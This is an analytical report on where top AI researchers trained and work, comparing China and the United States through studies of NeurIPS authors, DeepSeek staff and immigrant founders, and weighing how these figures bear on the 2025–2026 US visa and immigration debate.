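Chinese companies also recruit abroad. KrASIA found that ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou all looked for returnees at NeurIPS, where several had booths. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told the outlet that about 70% of the AI researchers they knew were staying in America and 30% were going back. This is only one student's impression, but it suggests a higher rate of return than the follow-up of 100 researchers, only ten of whom had moved to Chinese institutions. New graduates may be more willing to leave than people who settled years ago, which would explain the difference.

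Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved to China in 2020. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* attributes his move both to a "lavishly funded" new institute in Beijing and to his situation in America, where his ideas were marginal and his identity had made him an object of suspicion. It is difficult to say how much each of these influenced him.

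Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that thousands of Chinese researchers across the sciences are leaving for the same mixture of reasons, including uncertain American funding, closer scrutiny of people with ties to China, and larger research budgets in China. But the trend has been accelerating since the 2010s, so the measures of 2025 and 2026 can't have started it.

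### Who works at DeepSeek

The best career data on a single Chinese AI company come from the Hoover Institution's two studies of DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications that lists the institutions each author has given on papers over the years. Johnston and Zegart's (2026) update added two papers and used a stricter rule for whom to include.

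| | April 2025 edition | June 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The 30% follows from the counts in the 2026 edition. In both editions, a little more than half of DeepSeek's known researchers had never been at an institution outside China. That share fell by two points between editions, which is too small a change to mean much.

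Of the 49 people with American ties in the first edition, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and three of those nine were still at American institutions. The 2026 edition found 13 people with at least five years in the United States. Most had returned, and researchers who had stayed longer were no more likely to remain, though 13 people are too few to establish a general pattern.

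Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities act as stepping stones for researchers who then strengthen China. That may be true of some of them, but many Chinese researchers share the same name in Latin letters, so the records behind the claim can easily merge two people into one. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported an OpenAlex record that seemed to combine a paper's co-author with someone in biomedical research.

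Some of the DeepSeek records look like this too. The 2025 list of American institutions includes Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston, a cancer centre in Texas and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. One member of DeepSeek's core team supposedly spent eight years at UCLA and Optica, a society for optics researchers. The study also counts Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among the people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University in China. His catalogue entry may list the career of another Wenfeng Liang.

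Treating two people as one would give some researchers American experience they never had, so the true share who had never left China would be higher than 54%. It would also combine the two people's citations, which could help explain why the group with American ties looks so accomplished. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who took a master's degree in London without publishing there would appear never to have left China.

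Differences between the two editions are another reason for caution. Each identifies a core team of 31 people who appear on every paper it covers. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. In the 2025 edition, 14 of the 28 with known institutions had been only at Chinese ones, but in the 2026 edition the number was 10. Four of them are unlikely to have taken foreign posts in about a year while still working on DeepSeek's models. More likely, the catalogue or how it was processed changed. The core team's earlier median citation count also differs, at 501 in the 2025 edition and roughly 700 in the 2026 edition.

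The broad result probably still holds. DeepSeek built some of the world's best-known models, and about half or more of its staff had never studied or worked abroad. Chinese students deciding where to do a doctorate can see that staying home no longer rules out a career at a leading laboratory.

### Why few foreigners go to China

Chinese laboratories have attracted very few people from other countries, only 118 in Carnegie's sample, although the government has made recruiting scientists a national priority. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, according to an October 2026 New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times and The Star. The Star's summary of the report says China's AI boom has given local researchers good reason to stay but has not yet brought in scientists from overseas.

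Pay and good laboratories have helped keep Chinese graduates in China but have not been enough to attract Indians and Germans. Foreigners also have to consider the language, whether a spouse can find work, and how welcome their family will be.

The New York Times' *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks* reports that the visa set off a public backlash in China. The backlash grew so heated that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the criticism "outlandish" and accused opponents of misleading the public. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist tabloid Global Times, also defended the visa and said he saw fewer foreigners in China than in Japan or South Korea. The government has contributed to the mistrust by warning of hostile foreign powers and asking people to report possible spies.

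China's recruitment schemes long aimed mainly to bring back Chinese scientists who had gone abroad. From 2006 the government set up programmes for this purpose, the best known being the Thousand Talents Plan. ABC 17 News notes that the people the government hopes to attract include the thousands of Chinese researchers who left for advanced degrees. Carnegie does not count such returnees as newcomers, so a recruitment scheme could bring back hundreds of leading researchers without adding anyone to the 118.

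Teng (2026), in *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding*, reports for the news agency AFP that China is becoming popular even with academics whom the state has not tried to recruit, especially those early in their careers. One of them, Mejed Jebali, a Tunisian doctoral student in AI, mentioned the advanced laboratories and the government money for AI and quantum research. Students like him may not publish at NeurIPS for several years, and the 2025 sample is too early to test the newest incentives. But even if the number of newcomers doubled to 236, they would be only about one in 18 of the researchers in China.

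### Limits on leaving China

China has also made it harder for some people in AI to leave. New rules on entering and leaving the country took effect on 15 September 2026, but the government was already restricting some researchers and founders. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, AI Directory reports, citing The Wall Street Journal. China also reportedly barred the two co-founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving while regulators reviewed Meta's plan to buy the company for $2 billion.

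The reported cases involve founders and senior researchers, not the much larger number of students who leave for doctorates. But a student could reasonably take them into account. Someone at Stanford considering joining a Beijing start-up has to ask whether she could leave China again if she needed to, and this would matter more if she expected to be very successful.

Travel limits can therefore both keep people in China and discourage others from returning. The September rules came too late to affect the 2025 sample. In later editions, researchers who wanted to leave but could not would count towards China's retention rate just like those who were glad to stay.

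### How far the data separate push from pull

Ma says American restrictions and Chinese jobs both led more people to stay in China. Carnegie's figures show that more stayed, but not how much each cause contributed.

Nearly two thirds of the rise since 2019 in the share of Chinese graduates working in China came before the end of 2022. Jobs at DeepSeek and Moonshot can't explain that part of the rise, because both companies were founded in 2023, but jobs at older companies such as ByteDance might. The American measures of 2025 came too late to explain much of the rise, even after 2022.

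Proclamation 10043 took effect early enough to be a factor, but so did pandemic travel restrictions. In February 2020 the United States barred foreigners who had recently been in China, and China restricted arrivals the next month. China reopened in 2023, but in late 2025 there were still fewer than 30% as many flights between the two countries as before the pandemic, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Students might well hesitate to start a six-year doctorate in the United States if visiting their parents was difficult and expensive.

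The share of Chinese graduates working outside China and the United States, in places such as Singapore and Britain, fell slightly between 2022 and 2025. If American restrictions were the main reason graduates were not going to the United States, more should have gone to these other countries instead. This suggests the reason lies in China, but not conclusively, since some students may have been willing to leave China only for America.

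Proclamation 10043 applies only to Chinese nationals, yet Indian graduates also became more likely to work in their own country between 2019 and 2022. The samples were small, and Indians face visa problems of their own, but the shift suggests that measures aimed at China were not the only reason people stayed home.

Growth in Chinese doctoral training could have raised the retention rate even if neither country had become more or less attractive to work in. Suppose 100 Chinese graduates go on to doctorates, half in China and half in the United States. If 79% of the first group stay in China and 17% of the second group return, in line with the stay rates above, about 48 end up in China. If Chinese universities expand and only a quarter of the graduates go to the United States, the number rises to about 64, even with the same stay and return rates.

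Chinese universities expanded. *China AI Atlas* lists nearly eight times as many researchers in its 2023 doctoral group as in its 2015 group, and it attributes much of the change to training in China. Some of these researchers would have gone abroad if they could, and others would never have done a doctorate without the new places, but their career histories look the same.

A better test would compare graduates of Chinese universities that Proclamation 10043 affects with graduates of similar universities that it doesn't. If the proclamation kept people at home, the share of the first group going to the United States should have fallen further after 2020. The profiles that Ma and Yang used contain the necessary degrees and dates. But the proclamation names no universities, so researchers would have to work out from visa refusals which ones it affects.

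## How far US AI research depends on people educated abroad

Of the 3,514 top AI researchers in the 2025 sample who worked in the United States, 2,300 (about 65%) had taken their first degree in another country, according to the counts in Herald Economy. The equivalent share in China was about 3%.

About 1,250 of the 2,300 studied in China, slightly more than the 1,214 researchers in the United States with American first degrees. But the gap is under 40 people, and the sample may lean towards younger researchers, which would inflate the Chinese figure. It is safer to treat the two groups as equal in size.

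American AI research relied just as heavily on foreign universities six years earlier. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the make-up of the researchers at US institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample.

| First degree from | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 34.5% |
| China | 27% | 35.6% |
| All other countries | 42% | 29.8% |

The foreign-educated share was 69% in 2019 and 65% in 2025. The 2019 sample had only about 400 people at US institutions, so the difference could be due to chance. The share educated in China rose from 27% to 36%, which is probably too large a change to be chance.

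### Foreign-educated and foreign-born

The 65% counts researchers who took their first degree outside the United States, which is different from the share who are immigrants. It leaves out immigrants who took their first degree in the United States, such as Fei-Fei Li, and includes Americans who went to college abroad.

Immigrants with American first degrees probably outnumber Americans with foreign first degrees. If a fifth of the 1,214 researchers with American first degrees were born abroad, the foreign-born share would be about 72%, and it would take some 240 Americans with foreign first degrees to bring it back to 65%. The fifth is only an illustration, based on the foreign-born share of US science and engineering workers whose highest degree is a bachelor's, which the AAU quotes from the National Science Board.

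Direct figures exist for broader groups, but they measure slightly different things. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) gives the share of doctorates awarded to temporary visa holders. White House economists counted AI-relevant degrees awarded to people without US citizenship, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025). The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP), which researches immigration, counted international students in AI-related fields, according to Tech Newsday's *Immigrants plays key role in U.S. AI development* (2023). The figures for people already working come from the National Science Board, as reported by the AAU.

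| Group in the United States | Share | Who counts as foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Computing doctorates, 2024 | 61% | Temporary visa holders |
| AI-relevant doctorates, 2022 | 59% | Non-citizens |
| AI-relevant master's degrees, recent years | 40–60% | Non-citizens |
| Full-time graduate students in AI-related fields (2023 analysis) | 70% | International students |
| Computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, 2023 | 57% | People born abroad |
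| Computer and mathematical scientists with master's degrees, 2023 | 49% | People born abroad |

A student from Delhi counts as foreign by all these definitions while she earns her doctorate, but if she later becomes a citizen, she counts as foreign only by place of birth. According to the National Science Board, 55% of foreign-born science and engineering workers were naturalised citizens in 2023, and another 21% were permanent residents.

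The doctoral figures run from 57% to 61%, while the 70% figure covers all full-time graduate students, including master's students. An older study by CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology, found that two thirds of students in AI-related graduate programmes were international. People from abroad therefore almost certainly make up most of the country's doctoral-level AI talent, whichever definition one uses.

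The same can't be assumed of everyone who builds AI. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. They multiplied the number of people employed in each occupation by the share of its job adverts that involved building AI. Scaling the Carnegie sample up to the whole conference gives about 8,800 US-based authors. Even if none were students, they would make up less than 2% of that workforce.

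The estimate has no breakdown by birthplace, so it can't show how much the wider AI workforce depends on immigrants. That workforce probably depends on them less than AI research does, because the foreign-born share of science and engineering workers falls from 46% among those with doctorates to 20% among those with only a bachelor's degree. Any percentage would also depend on how AI workers are defined. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita counted nearly 28 million when they applied CSET's older definition, which was based on occupation alone.

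### Inside the companies

In July 2025 a venture capitalist shared a list of 44 people who he said made up Meta's new superintelligence team. His source was an anonymous Meta employee, according to Inshorts' *List claims to reveal names of 44 people in Meta's Superintelligence team*. His post listed half of the team (about 22 people) as being from China and three quarters (about 33) as first-generation immigrants, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*.

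Other outlets repeated the figures without doing their own count. NDTV's *List of 44 People in Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed* drew on the same post, and 凤凰网 repeated the 50% in its November 2026 summary of Damien Ma's Washington Post article. "From China" could mean born there, educated there or holding a Chinese passport.

The list also covers an unusual group, a few dozen recruits whom Meta had hired away from rivals. According to the list, 40% came from OpenAI, 20% from Google DeepMind and 15% from Scale AI, whose former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, runs the team. Even if every entry is right, the list leaves out Meta's many other AI researchers.

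The Economist found that 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reports. If the magazine traced every contributor's education, at most 15% earned their first degree at a Chinese university, compared with 36% of US-based researchers in the Carnegie sample.

Students may explain part of the gap, since they probably make up a large share of the Carnegie sample and few of them would have worked on GPT-5. A large commercial model also needs many engineers who don't publish research. The 15% leaves out people who were born in China and earned all their degrees elsewhere, so it doesn't measure how many contributors were immigrants.

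#### Founders

Three counts of immigrant founders use *Forbes* magazine's yearly list of promising AI companies. The earliest is CSET's *Most of America's Most Promising AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*. NFAP repeated the count in 2023, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, did so in 2025. Axios was the first to publish the institute's results, in *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). For comparison, *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (Anderson, 2026) covers the founders of all privately held American start-ups worth at least $1 billion.

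| Count | US companies | With at least one immigrant founder |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, AI companies | 50 | 66% |
| NFAP, AI companies, 2023 | 43 | 65% |
| Institute for Progress, AI companies, 2025 | 42 | 60% |
| Anderson, all sectors, 2026 | 775 | 59% |

The AI lists are too short for the drop from 66% to 60% to mean much. AI companies are also about as likely to have an immigrant founder as valuable American start-ups in general, 59% of which have one.

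These percentages make the immigrant role look larger than a count of people would, because a company qualifies if one of its founders is an immigrant. CSET also counted individual founders, and 53 of 125, or 42%, were immigrants. With two or three founders per company, about 70% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder by chance. CSET included founders who had come to the United States to work or study and later left.

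Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* gives a higher figure, 77%. This figure comes from NFAP and also includes companies founded by children of immigrants. Many of those founders will have been born in the United States, so current visa rules would never have applied to them.

The founders come from a different mix of countries than the researchers. India leads with nine founders, followed by China with eight and France with three, according to the Institute for Progress. In the Carnegie sample, Chinese graduates outnumber Indian ones by about fourteen to one. A fall in arrivals from China would therefore probably hurt research more than the founding of companies. Student visas matter for both groups. The Institute for Progress cites a CSET finding that more than 70% of the immigrant founders of leading AI start-ups first came to the United States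 on a student visa.

### If fewer Chinese graduates came

The share of Chinese graduates who work in the United States fell by a third between 2022 and 2025. If it fell by another third, to about 14%, and nothing else in the 2025 sample changed, about 830 Chinese graduates would work in the United States instead of 1,250. The country would lose about 417 of its 3,514 researchers, or 12%.

The US share of the sample would drop from 34% to 30%. If all 417 worked in China instead, China's share would rise from 41% to 45%.

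To fill the gap with its own graduates, the United States would need 34% more of them working in the country. Since about one in nine American graduates works abroad, its universities would have to produce about 470 more, raising the total from 1,369 to about 1,840. That is equivalent to adding four or five universities that each produce as many as MIT does. 凤凰网 reports that in The Economist's analysis of the 2025 conference, MIT was the largest American source of authors, with 1% of the total. Tsinghua accounted for 4%, and nine of the ten largest sources were Chinese.

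American universities awarded 50% more computing doctorates in 2024 than in 2014, according to the National Science Board. At that pace, growth of 34% would take about seven years. But most of those doctorates now go to people on temporary visas, and the rest of the field will keep growing in the meantime.

If the number of authors at the conference doubled between 2022 and 2025, as the number of papers did, the number with American first degrees grew by about a third, almost exactly the increase the scenario requires. Their share of the sample still fell from 19.8% to 13.3%, because the number with first degrees from other countries, above all China, grew faster. The scenario's 34% increase would have to come on top of the growth needed to keep that share from falling.

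Much of China's lead comes from having more graduates. In 2020 it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, against 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That is 3.4 times as many, while the Carnegie sample has 4.3 times as many Chinese graduates as American ones. If American science graduates reached the conference at the Chinese rate, the sample would have about 370 more of them, still short of 470. The comparison is crude because it sets one year's degrees against researchers of all ages, but it suggests that better teaching or more interest in AI would not be enough without more students.

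Persuading Americans abroad to come home would help only a little, because the sample includes only 155 of them. The United States could instead recruit from other countries, but it would need 40% more researchers from outside China than it has now.

In this scenario, the fall of 417 researchers would come mainly from students who never arrived rather than from people leaving, since most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed. It would therefore take years to build up. The scenario also treats all researchers as equally productive, which they aren't, and losing 20 of the most productive could do more damage than losing 400 others.

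### The reliance as a strength

The United States employs more than twice as many of the researchers in the Carnegie sample as it trained. Other countries paid for most of these researchers' schooling and first degrees, and American laboratories benefit from their work. The United States has about a quarter of China's population and would struggle to produce as many graduates, but it can make up some of the difference by recruiting from other countries. According to 凤凰网, Ma argues that rapid US progress at the frontier of AI depends heavily on talent from China.

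The argument is strongest if the people who come also stay, and most do. According to the National Science Board, about three quarters of those who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States on temporary visas were still in the country after five years, and about two thirds after ten.

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 1980 and 2019. It matches their dissertations with their later papers, and those papers with the patents that cite them. A quarter of the graduates who kept publishing had left the United States within 15 years. The share in AI was between 20% and 30%, and the rate across all fields has been stable for decades.

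The quarter who left is a share of all graduates, including Americans. About half of all graduates were foreign, so if nearly everyone who left was foreign, about half of the foreign graduates had left after 15 years.

Shvadron and colleagues also examined whose patents cite the graduates' research. American patent owners, mostly companies, accounted for about 70% of the patent citations to work that emigrants published before they left, and about 50% of those to work they published afterwards. The destination country's share rose from 2% to 10%. The team concludes that the United States gains from training foreign scientists even when they leave.

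The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because American owners also account for about half of patent citations to foreign science in general. American companies seem to use an emigrant's later work about as much as they use the work of scientists who never studied in America. The drop of 20 points is more useful because it roughly indicates what the country loses when a researcher leaves. Patents also miss a great deal, and would show little of what Yang Zhilin took back to Beijing or what Moonshot AI has built since.

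### The reliance as a risk

#### Changes in policy

New students are more exposed to changes in visa policy than established researchers. Only 24% of foreign-born science and engineering workers were on temporary visas in 2023, and a new visa fee or a suspension of interviews matters much less to people with citizenship or green cards. The share on temporary visas is probably higher among the 2,300 foreign-educated researchers in the Carnegie sample, many of whom are still students.

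Foreign enrolment in science and engineering at American universities fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, according to the National Science Board, mainly because foreign master's enrolment fell by 24%. The decline may now be reaching doctoral programmes. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) reports fewer foreign applications to both master's and doctoral programmes for autumn 2026 than for the previous year. Universities also made fewer offers at both levels.

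The council represents graduate schools, which want foreign students, and its survey is not specific to AI. The drop in offers may be due to fewer good applicants or to less money for doctoral places, and only the first would show that students were turning away from America.

The United States' lead in attracting foreign students was shrinking well before 2025. Between 2017 and 2023 the number of foreign students there fell by 3%, while Canada's rose by 85%, Britain's by 72% and Germany's by 63%, though the United States still had more than any other country. These figures cover all subjects, and few of those students would have written a NeurIPS paper, but they show that students who decide against the United States can study elsewhere.

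More than a third of top AI researchers in the United States come from Chinese universities, so a decision by either the Chinese or the US government could reduce the number of new arrivals.

#### Security

Critics of foreign recruitment argue that students and researchers carry American technology to rival countries. The Hoover Institution traced some DeepSeek researchers from American institutions back to China. Their moves are good evidence that people take their expertise with them, but not that any of these researchers took secrets.

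Security measures can drive researchers away. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the US government had racially profiled them, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Several Chinese researchers and engineers also described US customs officers confiscating and searching their own or their friends' electronic devices. The United States gets half of its foreign-educated AI researchers from China, so it stands to lose more from such measures than a country that gets only a few.

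#### Training at home

Some critics argue that a country that can recruit scientists from abroad has less reason to train its own, and some also say that foreign students take places Americans would have filled. School results give the first argument some support. The National Science Board reports that American pupils' maths scores have fallen since 2019, and that in 2023 the country's 13- and 14-year-olds did no better than average in international tests of maths, science and computing. But the scores fell after the pandemic, and it is hard to see how foreign doctoral students could have caused that.

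The evidence that foreign students displace Americans is weaker. Between 2014 and 2024, the number of computing bachelor's degrees awarded in the United States more than doubled, while the number of doctorates grew by half. Many Americans evidently want to study computing, but fewer go on to a doctorate. One reason may be that computing graduates can often earn a good salary straight away. Foreign students have an extra reason to spend five or six years on a doctorate, because it can also help them settle in the United States.

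If that is right, sending foreign students away would leave many doctoral places empty, and the laboratories that depend on those students would do less research. If critics are right that foreign students displace Americans, Americans would fill the places within a few years. The degree figures don't show which view is right, because they record who took each place but not who else applied.

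## September to December 2026: the study in the immigration debate

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published their study five days after Trump renewed the $100,000 payment for H-1B workers. Within three weeks, some news outlets had used it to report that China had overtaken the United States, while others had used it to report that China was struggling to recruit foreigners.

### Opposite headlines

The late September coverage led with the shares of researchers working in China (41%) and the United States (34%). The News International opened its story by saying that Silicon Valley's pull on China's top AI minds was "fading fast". Stan reported the two shares, the rise in Chinese retention and the growing Chinese share of US-based researchers, but left out the net flows.

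Herald Economy wrongly reported in a subheading that China had overtaken the United States as the leading country for absorbing global talent. By the article's own counts, the United States had 2,300 researchers from other countries and China had 118.

The New York Times took a different angle in October. Its story, as reprinted by The Straits Times, opens by contrasting the Trump administration, which had made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, with the Chinese government, which had made recruiting top scientists a national priority. That contrast made it surprising that America still attracted so many more of them. IANS's summary of the story said that more Chinese researchers were staying home but omitted that China had become the largest workplace.

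IANS also wrote that the Chinese share of US-based researchers had grown, contrary to expectations that tighter immigration rules would reduce the flow. Although the share of Chinese graduates who work in the United States had fallen by a third, a reader could easily conclude from IANS's account that the rules had kept few people away.

Both sides of the immigration debate can use either headline. People can cite "China overtakes" to argue that America should recruit more, or to complain that American universities have trained a rival. They can cite "China struggles to recruit" to argue for openness, because America's lead is in attracting foreigners, or to defend the new restrictions, because researchers seem to come anyway.

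### Who used the study

Ma has used the study in public more than anyone else. On 15 October he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), a non-profit in New York. The event page, NCUSCR's *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition*, includes the question of what the United States can do "to attract and keep top AI researchers". The page gives the workplace shares for 2022 and 2025 but leaves out the net gain, so the American position looks weaker than it does in the full study.

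In November, Ma called in The Washington Post for the United States to rescind Proclamation 10043, the order from Trump's first term that restricts Chinese graduate students. 凤凰网's Chinese summary, *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), reports the proposal and names him as the article's author.

The call for repeal depends on Ma's judgement as well as his figures, because Ma and Yang did not measure the effect of the 2020 order in the Carnegie Endowment study. They linked to it as their example of the visa rules that keep Chinese researchers at home.

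According to 凤凰网, the article begins with Kaiming He, who did his famous work on image recognition at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. His career shows how much the United States can gain from a Chinese graduate, but he is a poor example of the order's effects because he earned his doctorate in Hong Kong.

The summary also describes an OpenAI livestream in April 2026, after which people on social media said that at least half of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, were ethnically Chinese. This is weak evidence about immigration policy, because some of those researchers may be American citizens who grew up in California, and visa rules would not affect them.

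According to 凤凰网, *Nature* cited the study in October for the rise in China's retention rate, the figure that best supports a story about Chinese success.

No member of Congress, federal official or AI company appears to have cited the study publicly by early December 2026. General news coverage contains no report of a citation, though a remark at a hearing or a company's letter to a government department could easily go unreported.

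The timing may be part of the reason. The government had completed its main student visa rule in July, and Trump renewed the H-1B payment before the study came out. The comment period for the proposed $103,265 H-1B fee closed the day after publication. The first major proposal to follow the study was a $70,000 fee for international students who want to work in the United States after graduating. PBS News' *How the Trump administration’s crackdown on international students could affect the economy* (2026) describes this fee as the latest in a series of measures aimed at scholars from abroad.

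### The case for easier entry

Ma wants to remove one barrier. Simon argues more broadly for educational cooperation with China, saying that restrictions risk weakening America's talent base more than they harm China.

China's lead in the Carnegie sample could depend on a fairly small number of researchers. China employs 660 more of them than the United States does, so the two would be level if 330 of those in China worked in America instead. If all 330 were Chinese graduates, the share of Chinese graduates working in the United States would rise from 21% to about 27%, roughly halfway back to its 2022 level. A full return to the 2022 level would give the United States about 40% of the sample and China about 35%, almost exactly the reverse of the actual result. Ma and Yang did not publish these calculations.

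Repealing the order would probably not have much effect. It had already been in force for two and a half years by the 2022 conference, so the higher share that year does not show what would happen without it. However, many of the Chinese graduates in that sample had arrived before the order and never had to face it.

The rise in Chinese retention is difficult for either side to use as evidence because it has two possible explanations. If visa rules keep students at home, repeal should bring some of them back to American universities, but if good jobs keep them there, most would stay whatever the United States did. The share who work in third countries fell slightly, which favours the second explanation.

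But the case for Ma's proposal does not depend on visas being the main cause. If only one in ten of the Chinese graduates who now work in China would have gone to the United States without the order, that is about 400 people in the sample, more than the 330 needed to draw level. If the figure is one in a hundred, repeal would add about 40 people, which would hardly change the national totals but could matter to the laboratories that hired them. The case for repeal then depends on whether the order prevents enough harm to justify losing even a few dozen researchers.

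Funding could also limit the effect. In *Reverse Brain Drain*, Chen examines cuts to American research funding, alongside visa rules and Chinese recruitment packages, as reasons why scientists leave for China. A student the government would now admit still needs a funded university place, and American universities made fewer offers to foreign doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025.

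The Keep STEM Talent Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Rounds introduced in 2025, would exempt people from the limits on green cards if they had an advanced science or engineering degree from an American university and a job offer. This would help people born in China and India most, because they wait longest. Most foreign doctoral graduates already stay for at least five years, so the bill might do more to free them from years of depending on one employer than to raise the number who stay. It could also make an American doctorate more attractive to students choosing between countries.

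### The security case for tighter screening

Trump justified the 2020 order on security grounds. His administration cited security again in July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security completed its rule on fixed terms for foreign students (Law360, *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students*). The administration said that its changes would combat visa fraud and strengthen national security (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). Hooker (2026), in *‘Compromised national security’*, quotes the argument that the old system had "created an environment ripe for immigration fraud".

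Quaggin reports that legal experts condemned the changes. Boggs (2026), in *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education*, argues that a seemingly technical change could disrupt university teaching and research. Schwartz (2026), in *Did Trump just wreck international academia in the US?*, found education experts worried about America's academic leadership.

The Carnegie study has no data on fraud or theft, so it cannot show whether either side is right about them. But it suggests that the fraud argument applies poorly to the researchers it covers. A doctoral student with a paper at NeurIPS is clearly not enrolling in courses just to stay in the country, yet she would probably have to apply for an extension too.

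A more serious worry is that researchers legally take valuable knowledge home. The Stanford Review, a student publication, complains that many of China's leading AI researchers earned doctorates at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon and then went home with "the tacit art of doing research". Screening students for links to the Chinese military doesn't stop them from learning skills such as how to choose a good research problem.

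Some politicians would go further than screening. In March 2025 Representative Riley Moore introduced the Stop CCP VISAs Act, which would bar all Chinese nationals from student visas. The 100 Chinese graduates whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed give a rough idea of what the United States would lose. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions and 10 had gone to Chinese ones. If such a law had kept all 100 out, the United States would have avoided training the 10 but also lost the 87 who stayed.

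It also would not have removed the ten from Chinese research. Many would presumably have stayed in China, or trained in another country and returned. China would have lost whatever they could learn only in America.

Moore's supporters could reply that head counts are the wrong measure, because one returnee can matter more than dozens of ordinary researchers. Yang Zhilin, for example, founded Moonshot AI, which now competes with the leading American companies. But nobody could have known in 2015 which Tsinghua graduate would found a rival, and a rule strict enough to be sure of excluding Yang would also have excluded many who stayed in the United States.

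Restrictions can also deny China less and less. More than half of DeepSeek's researchers have never had an affiliation outside China, according to a Hoover Institution study. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the study's view that the United States can no longer close the talent gap through visa curbs or export controls alone. That view still leaves room for restrictions, and the study also found that most of the DeepSeek researchers who had trained in America went home. Both supporters and opponents of tighter rules can therefore cite it.

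Experts remain divided on greater openness. In November, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* included both supporters and critics.

#### Do the numbers show that the rules are harmless?

A defender of the restrictions could argue that any serious damage should have shown by now. Five years after Proclamation 10043, the United States still had 2,300 foreign-educated researchers in the sample, about half of them from China.

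But the 2,300 built up over decades. Since most of the established Chinese researchers stayed, the share of Chinese graduates working in America must have fallen mainly because of newer researchers. The decline among recent graduates was therefore probably steeper than the overall drop of one third.

This is evidence that fewer are coming, but it doesn't show that the order is the cause. Ma and Yang could learn more by counting only people who earned their first degrees after 2020, since the order was in force from the start for them, and comparing how many went to the United States with how many went to other countries.

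The sample is even weaker evidence about the effects of the visa restrictions and research cuts of 2025 and 2026, which came too late to be reflected in it. The experts whom IANS cites also warned of this.

### The case for protecting American workers

The White House defends its H-1B proclamations mainly as protecting American jobs and wages. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin share that concern. Their H-1B and L-1 Visa Reform Act, introduced in September 2025, would set stricter wage and recruitment requirements for employers. It would also give priority to workers with higher degrees in science and engineering, which would help most of the Carnegie sample.

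Durbin sponsors both this bill, which is meant to stop companies from using the H-1B to hold down pay, and the Keep STEM Talent Act, which would let foreign graduates of American universities settle permanently. The two are compatible, because a worker with a green card can change jobs freely and is therefore harder to underpay.

The Carnegie study does not cover pay, so it cannot show whether foreign researchers lower anyone's wages. About 89% of the American graduates in the sample work in the United States, which suggests that competition has not driven many abroad. The study also cannot test the claim that foreign students discourage Americans from starting doctorates, since people who never became researchers would not be in the sample.

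Very few H-1B workers are top AI researchers. The 2,300 researchers in the sample correspond to about 5,700 people at the whole conference. Even if all of them needed a new H-1B in the same year, they would fill less than 7% of the 85,000 places. The actual number would be far lower, because many have green cards, work for universities or are still students. Congress could exempt all of them with almost no effect on a policy meant to protect programmers' wages.

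The proposed H-1B fee would discourage lower-paid hires most, as the administration intends. An H-1B worker can normally stay for six years, so a fee of $103,265 comes to about $17,200 a year. That would add 14% to the cost of an engineer on $120,000 but only about 3% to the cost of a researcher on $500,000. The fee could keep out AI researchers at start-ups, which often pay partly in shares, but not the stars whom Meta and OpenAI compete to hire.

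### The case for training more Americans

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the competition depends mainly on cultural and structural conditions rather than chips or subsidies. It says people who never left China are building the country's most advanced AI, and describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". That description is too strong, because the Hoover Institution found American affiliations for 80 DeepSeek researchers, and mistaken identities are unlikely to account for all of them.

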